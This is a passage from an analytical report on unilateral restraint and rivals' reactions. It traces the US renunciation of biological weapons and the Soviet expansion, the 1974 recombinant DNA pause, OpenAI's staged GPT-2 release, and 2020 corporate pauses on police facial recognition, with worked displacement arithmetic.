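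Meselson's argument and the message to poorer countries both depended on how others would react, but the military case did not. If the weapons added little to American security, giving them up would barely weaken the country even if the Soviet Union kept its own, so Nixon could act without asking for anything in return.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in July 1969, but the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that the two superpowers then removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing on 10 April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security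 Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

By then the Soviet leadership had already approved an expansion of its biological weapons programme that the treaty would forbid. Leitenberg dates the approval to the end of 1971, while Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says only that it came between 1969 and 1971. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. Zilinskas traces Biopreparat to a secret order of 1971, but Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, says that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, formed and funded it in 1973 and 1974.

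Davis estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at 52 sites at its height, and that another 15,000 worked in Ministry of Defence facilities. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any Biopreparat site. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research and production facilities in the whole programme. Davis's count of sites is probably higher partly because he includes workshops and garages.

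Few of these people officially knew what the work was for. According to slides for a book presentation at the University of Maryland (2013), one institute had a staff of 4,200, of whom 30 were cleared to know that its purpose was offensive. A senior scientist in the programme thought anyone with experience could have guessed its purpose.

In 1979 an accident at a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk caused an outbreak that killed at least 68 people. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the complaints were harming the treaty. Western governments learned the programme's real size only from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. When Pasechnik defected, the Soviet Union had been expanding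 its programme for about 18 years, counting from the end of 1971.

American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about its biological weapons programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, though Politburo papers show that he knew about it. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted it and promised to end it, but he left the officials who had run it in their jobs. Talks on access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996. Three of those laboratories are still closed to outsiders, and Russia now says that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme.

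### Four explanations for the expansion

Historians and former officials have proposed several reasons for the expansion, which differ in what they imply about American restraint.

| Explanation | Why the programme grew | Effect of the American renunciation | Was the Soviet Union a fixed rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Soviet officials thought the American programme continued in secret | None, because they did not believe it | Yes |
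| Deception | American agents told them that it continued | The false messages cancelled any good effect | No, but it reacted to the messages, not to the restraint |
| Domestic pressure | Soviet scientists wanted money and the armed forces wanted new technology | Little | Yes |
| Opportunity | Soviet leaders saw a chance to be the only power with these weapons | It made the weapons more attractive | No, and restraint backfired |

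There is plenty of evidence that the Soviets did not believe the American renunciation. Davis writes that the Soviet Union did not think the Americans "would be so foolish" as to give up their weapons. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and its leader, the health minister Boris Petrovsky, complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, that the KGB had assured them the Americans were still working on biological weapons.

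Most of this evidence concerns the people who carried out the programme, not those who ordered it. The tour came after the decision to expand. The KGB offered the scientists no proof, and a government that knew the Americans had stopped would have had good reason to tell its scientists that they had not. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth but may not have told the officers and officials below them.

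The United States made its own renunciation harder for the Soviets to believe. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed false information about chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet officer secretly working for the United States. After the president renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they contradicted him by adding the claim that America still had a hidden biological weapons programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

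Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their joint history and say it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger passage, in which they say the operation may have led to a massive expansion of one part of the programme.

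Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former officials and senior scientists, and had found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers he obtained. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they would be unlikely to discuss intelligence from 1970. The deception could also have had some influence given the timing, because the messages ended only months before the expansion was approved.

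The evidence for domestic pressure is better. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and Soviet biology was far behind by the time this ended in 1964. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted the money to catch up. According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 urging the Soviet Union to use the new biotechnology for weapons. Colleagues remembered him saying that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be invented, and Pasechnik knew of the memorandum only through friends. Still, almost all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed said that Ovchinnikov did the most to win support for the programme.

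His main ally in the armed forces was General Yefim Smirnov, who already ran the biological weapons programme. Smirnov faced officers who thought the programme was achieving little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened these sceptics, because the Americans had said they were closing their own programme for its lack of military value. If Zilinskas is right, the renunciation encouraged restraint inside the Soviet Ministry of Defence, but not enough for the sceptics to prevail.

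Smirnov probably told the sceptics that the Americans had only moved their weapons work into companies and universities. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, and nobody in the room could have disproved the claim. Inspectors with access to American laboratories would have made it harder to sustain, though they could not have searched every company and university.

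Of the explanations for the Soviet expansion, only opportunity makes American restraint a cause. The University of Maryland slides list the chance of a unilateral advantage among the Soviet motives, and cite Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, on the cynicism of the ministries involved. The New York Review of Books similarly describes the treaty as a chance for Moscow to gain a monopoly. In Zilinskas's account of the military argument, however, Soviet planners wanted the surprise of weapons that no adversary knew about or could defend against. Such weapons would have been useful even if the United States had kept its own.

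The opportunity explanation also requires Soviet leaders to have believed that the Americans had stopped, while the first two explanations require them to have believed that the Americans had not. Both kinds of explanation could be partly true if different officials believed different things, or if the programme's supporters used whichever argument suited their audience.

Zilinskas concludes by listing six factors behind the Soviet decision: the existing programme, a civilian industry that could hide a larger programme, the scientists' lobbying, the armed forces' desire for Western technology, the military balance with the United States and China, and the good chance of keeping the work secret. He does not include the American decision to stop. Nothing the United States did about its own weapons could have removed the motive that China provided. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border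 in 1969, and one Soviet general recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the east for every one in the west. Many of the former scientists thought China was the intended target.

The Soviet program would therefore probably have expanded even if the United States had continued its own. Smirnov's claim about American weapons research would then have been true, and he would have won the argument more easily. The assumption that a rival's behavior is fixed looks roughly correct for the decision to expand. It is less certain for the size of the expansion, because Soviet leaders could have expanded the program further if they believed the United States was weak or cheating. The Soviet military archives are closed, and most of the witnesses were scientists too junior to know why their leaders had acted.

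### Was the renunciation a mistake?

Even if the renunciation did not cause the Soviet programme to grow, giving up its own weapons might have left the United States worse off. Davis argues that the American programme had produced usable weapons, contrary to the impression Nixon gave. Those weapons could have let the United States retaliate in kind, but they would not have protected anyone from disease, and the United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation. American allies were probably in more danger than the United States. Leitenberg found no evidence that Soviet biological weapons could have reached the American mainland beyond Alaska, though Davis had written in 1999 that they could.

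Western governments also became less vigilant, which was a more serious loss. After 1969, Davis writes, they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and moved or retired the specialists who understood these weapons. In 1979, even after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, a senior British official called the threat "nebulous". These governments had assumed that the Soviet Union would follow the American example, which is the opposite error to the fixed-rival assumption. They could have kept their analysts after giving up the weapons.

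The United States may also have lost some bargaining power, because by the time it negotiated the treaty it had already promised to destroy its stocks and had little left to offer in return for inspections. But the Soviet Union had refused to accept more than a handful of inspections even for a nuclear test ban, and the Americans had themselves agreed to remove the British provisions.

Meselson's prediction about copying proved largely correct. Leitenberg found that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work visible in the American programme before 1969, and that Soviet designers had apparently used technical details the Pentagon had carelessly published. The renunciation could not undo what the Soviet Union had already learned, but it stopped the United States from developing more for others to copy.

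The renunciation also prepared the way for the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, which almost every country has since joined. In 1980 the members agreed that the ban extends to weapons made with genetic engineering, as *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* recounts. The treaty did not stop every government that wanted these weapons. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified it, dated its own programme to at least 1974. The renunciation plausibly dissuaded some governments, especially those that would have looked to the superpowers for evidence that such weapons were worth having, but nobody can count how many would have built them if the United States had kept its own.

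The treaty also constrained the Soviet Union somewhat, because it had to hide its weapons and so could not use them openly as a deterrent. The prospect of inspections had a clearer effect. According to the University of Maryland slides, by November 1986 the Politburo was discussing a timetable for destroying its biological stockpiles, because it expected a future treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The Ministry of Defence and Biopreparat won repeated delays, destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989, and advanced research continued. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent six years negotiating inspections under that treaty, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

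## Voluntary holds by scientists and companies

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain genetic experiments. They had no treaty and no power to punish anyone, and many of those colleagues competed with them for discoveries. The Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time.

### The recombinant DNA halt

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University planned an experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. The laboratory would put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

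Other researchers carried on with related work. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer joined plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) that carried resistance to antibiotics. In 1973 they and John Morrow, one of Berg's students, cloned frog DNA in bacteria. Berg had not known about the experiment and was upset to lose the credit for cloning animal genes first. But Morrow had picked frog DNA because it seemed less hazardous than virus DNA, so Berg's restraint lost him scientific priority but did not lead to someone else doing the dangerous experiment.

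In their letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked all scientists to join in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. They asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria, so work like Morrow's could continue. The deferral was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards, and the letter called for an international meeting early the next year.

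About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under strict precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their recommendations into guidelines in 1976, with four levels of laboratory security. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

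Berg and Singer, who both helped organise Asilomar, wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists had "universally observed" the halt, although many disliked it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same phrase, and Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) relies on Berg for the same claim. None of these accounts names a laboratory that broke the halt, but nobody inspected laboratories, and nobody outside the Soviet weapons programme could have known what its scientists were doing.

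Foreign competitors were suspicious. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) report that the Swiss-based biologist Charles Weissmann recalled a colleague's fear that the Americans were creating a "closed shop" by exploiting their own early results while discouraging others from using the technique. Critics made much the same charge against Anthropic half a century later. Britain nevertheless set up a working party within days of the letter. That November, its chairman, Ashby (1974), wrote to Berg that the members agreed the pause had been valuable because it had prompted researchers to assess the situation.

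### Why the halt held, and what competition did next

The halt required little of scientists because it lasted seven months, covered a narrow set of experiments and ended with a meeting. Grace reports that the organisers kept the list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it. The field was also small enough for Berg to choose the Asilomar guests himself.

Shared funders probably helped the halt hold, though they did not enforce it. The NIH paid for most American recombinant DNA projects, and according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), NIH grants also reached some European laboratories. A scientist who defied the letter would have had to explain himself to the colleagues who reviewed his next grant application. Many scientists also feared that politicians would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves, and a lawyer's talk at Asilomar about liability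 for accidents frightened the audience.

Commercial interest was weak in 1974 but already present. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods that November, during a halt that both men had signed. The application required none of the experiments the halt ruled out. But Stanford's biochemists worried that seeking a patent would look bad while they were telling everyone else to go slowly, and Berg feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety.

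The rules came under more strain once scientists were racing for a product. Several teams wanted to clone the insulin gene, and Yi recounts that one team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The scientists learned of the breach on 4 February 1977 but kept working with the clones until early March, and later destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

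Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, avoided the rules legally. The guidelines required a maximum-security laboratory for cloning natural human DNA, because it might carry unknown and dangerous fragments. They did not restrict artificial genes, so Genentech hired chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch, and in 1978 it used the gene to make insulin in bacteria. Nvidia would later work around an export limit in a similar way, by designing chips to fall just below it. Unlike Nvidia, Genentech also avoided much of the hazard the rule was meant to prevent, because an artificial gene would not contain the unknown fragments.

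International competition then helped loosen the rules. In February 1976, the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists, recommended that Western Europe adopt the American guidelines, though it regarded them as the upper limit of what was necessary. Britain wrote its own code, with stricter laboratory requirements. But in 1977, France's control commission approved an experiment with virus DNA in a moderate-security laboratory, while the American guidelines required the highest security level for the same work. EMBO's secretary, John Tooze, pressed for looser rules at an NIH hearing that December, and The New York Times reported that Europeans were already doing studies still barred in the United States. The NIH relaxed its guidelines a year later.

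The evidence also supported relaxation. An EMBO experiment tested whether recombinant molecules carrying a mouse virus's DNA could infect mouse cells, and found none as infectious as the virus's own DNA. By 1995, Berg and Singer could cite millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented harm to public health. Because the rules were relaxed as fear subsided, we can't tell from this episode whether they would have survived competition if the danger had proved real. The behavior of private companies is more encouraging. The guidelines did not bind them, but Grace finds that they complied anyway, often more rigorously than universities, because they had strong incentives to do so and more money for safety.

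### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" in a statement quoted by ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

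OpenAI acknowledged in February that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. In its August update, OpenAI said that misuse of the latest version or a finding by a research partner could still change its plan to release the full model.

By then, according to VentureBeat, five organisations had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. That same month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published *OpenGPT-2*, a 1.5-billion-parameter copy that anyone could download. They pointed out that delaying a release works only if the model is hard to copy. OpenAI's hold therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months, and for the remaining two or three months people could get one elsewhere. When OpenAI released the full model, it noted that larger language models had been available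 since August and said it had continued its staged release to give the field a test case.

OpenAI reported in November that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is some evidence that the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared, since people could also have misused the August copy. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that people had misused its next model, GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than the political disinformation OpenAI had focused on.

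Outsiders disagreed about whether the delay had been worthwhile. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group that includes OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that it was "a useful experiment" that showed how hard publication decisions can be. Vanya Cohen, who had helped copy the model, thought that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were then the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

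The clearest case of someone following OpenAI's restraint was that of Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who built his own version of GPT-2. He planned to release it in the summer of 2019 but decided not to after talking to OpenAI and others. A year later he co-founded EleutherAI, which set out to build open copies of GPT-3 and so helped to supply the kind of model that OpenAI was withholding.

Larger laboratories also became more guarded about releasing models, but it is hard to say how much GPT-2 influenced them. In January 2020 Google declined to release a demonstration of its chatbot Meena, citing concerns about safety and bias. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 that year without publishing the model. Both companies also had a commercial reason to withhold their models, and it grew stronger as the models became more valuable.

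### Police facial recognition in 2020

In the weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, three technology companies gave up some or all of their facial recognition business. IBM told Congress on Monday 8 June 2020 that it would leave the market. Amazon announced on Wednesday that police could not use its Rekognition software for a year, according to New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). Microsoft said on Thursday that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it, according to Vanian's *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* (2020).

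The pledges differed in what they gave up. Route Fifty's *IBM bows out of facial recognition market* (2020) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not IBM, as the vendors with most of the market, so IBM probably had less to lose. Microsoft said it was already not selling to American police departments. Amazon's halt was more surprising, because the company had defended its technology, Rekognition, against researchers who found that it often misjudged the sex of people with darker skin. Amazon still let groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims use Rekognition.

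The order of events suggests copying, but all three companies were also responding to the same protests. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, described its peers' influence more directly. In July 2020 it announced that it had stopped using facial recognition in its shops (Gadgets 360, 2021), and it said the decision was partly a response to other large companies rethinking the technology. Reuters also investigated the chain's cameras, so Rite Aid had another reason to stop.

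Specialist vendors kept selling to police, as *Tech Giants Face Off With Police* noted that month. One of them, Clearview AI, lets police compare a face with billions of photographs collected from the internet. Clearview did not need to react to remain available. Its continued sales count as displacement only if police who would have used Amazon's or IBM's software turned to Clearview instead.

There is no national count of American police searches that would show whether this happened, and it is hard to tell from Clearview's own figures whether use surged after the June pledges. The company said that more than 600 police agencies had started using its product in the year to January 2020, and claimed 2,400 by August. But a client list obtained by BuzzFeed News showed that people at more than 2,200 organisations, including some private companies, already had accounts in February. In 2023 Clearview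 told the BBC that it had run nearly a million searches for American police. Police use therefore continued on a large scale, but we can't tell whether it was higher or lower than it would have been without the pledges.

The pledges have lasted unevenly:

- **IBM** had promised to stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition, a qualification that AI Business (2021) also noted. In 2023 The Verge reported that it had won a British government contract, worth about £55 million, for a system that would match faces for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its pledge because the system would not be used for mass surveillance.
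- **Amazon** had hoped that Congress would pass rules within a year. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the halt indefinitely. In January 2024, according to Computer Weekly, a Justice Department list of AI projects disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition. The software can also identify objects, so the entry does not prove that the FBI was matching faces.
- **Microsoft** kept its restriction and in 2024 also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

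The scientists who halted some recombinant DNA experiments could lift the halt themselves at the Asilomar conference. Amazon and Microsoft tied their pauses on facial recognition sales to police to action by Congress, which they could lobby but not control, so a temporary pause could easily become permanent or be quietly narrowed.

### Peers who copy and outsiders who substitute

| Hold | Who held back too, and how soon | Who filled the gap, and how soon |
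|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Molecular biologists in the United States and Europe, almost immediately | Nobody known during the halt. European laboratories went ahead of American rules in 1977 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | At least one independent replicator, within months. Larger laboratories' motives are unclear | Five organisations replicated it and one team published a full-sized copy, within about six months |
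| Police facial recognition, 2020 | Amazon after two days and Microsoft after three | Specialist vendors were already selling to police. How many customers moved is unknown |

A company is more likely to copy a rival's restraint if both answer to the same people. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft sell to the public and to other businesses, so the harm to their reputations from selling facial recognition to the police could outweigh what they earned from it. Clearview's main customers were the police, so it would have lost most of its business if it had stopped selling to them as IBM did.

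Concern for reputation among peers encourages restraint only if those peers value restraint. Molecular biologists who ignored Berg's letter in 1974 risked disapproval. Researchers who copied GPT-2 in 2019 could instead win credit for opening up a model that OpenAI, a well-funded company, had withheld, because many people in their shared field admired openness more than caution.

In the facial recognition case, a fixed-rival estimate, which assumes that other companies don't react, could miss two opposite effects: peers may also stop, and specialists may take over some of the searches. Suppose, for illustration, that IBM's software handles 50 police searches a week, its two large peers' software handles 350 and specialists' software handles 600. If IBM stops and nobody reacts, searches fall by 50. If both peers also stop, 400 searches lose their supplier, and if specialists take over 240 of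 these, the total falls by 160. The estimate of 50 is too low because the peers cut more searches than the specialists add. Displacement, which combines the two reactions, is −2.2 because the other companies together cut a further 110 searches, 2.2 times IBM's 50.

If specialists had taken on 350 searches, the total would have fallen by exactly 50. The fixed-rival estimate would then have been correct even though every rival had reacted.

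The result also depends on how much more dangerous the substitute is, as in the earlier example of Labs A and B. If a search with a specialist's software were twice as likely to lead to a wrongful arrest, the 240 searches that specialists took over would cause more wrongful arrests than the original 400 would have. A national law of the kind Microsoft was waiting for could have prevented this by applying to the specialists too.
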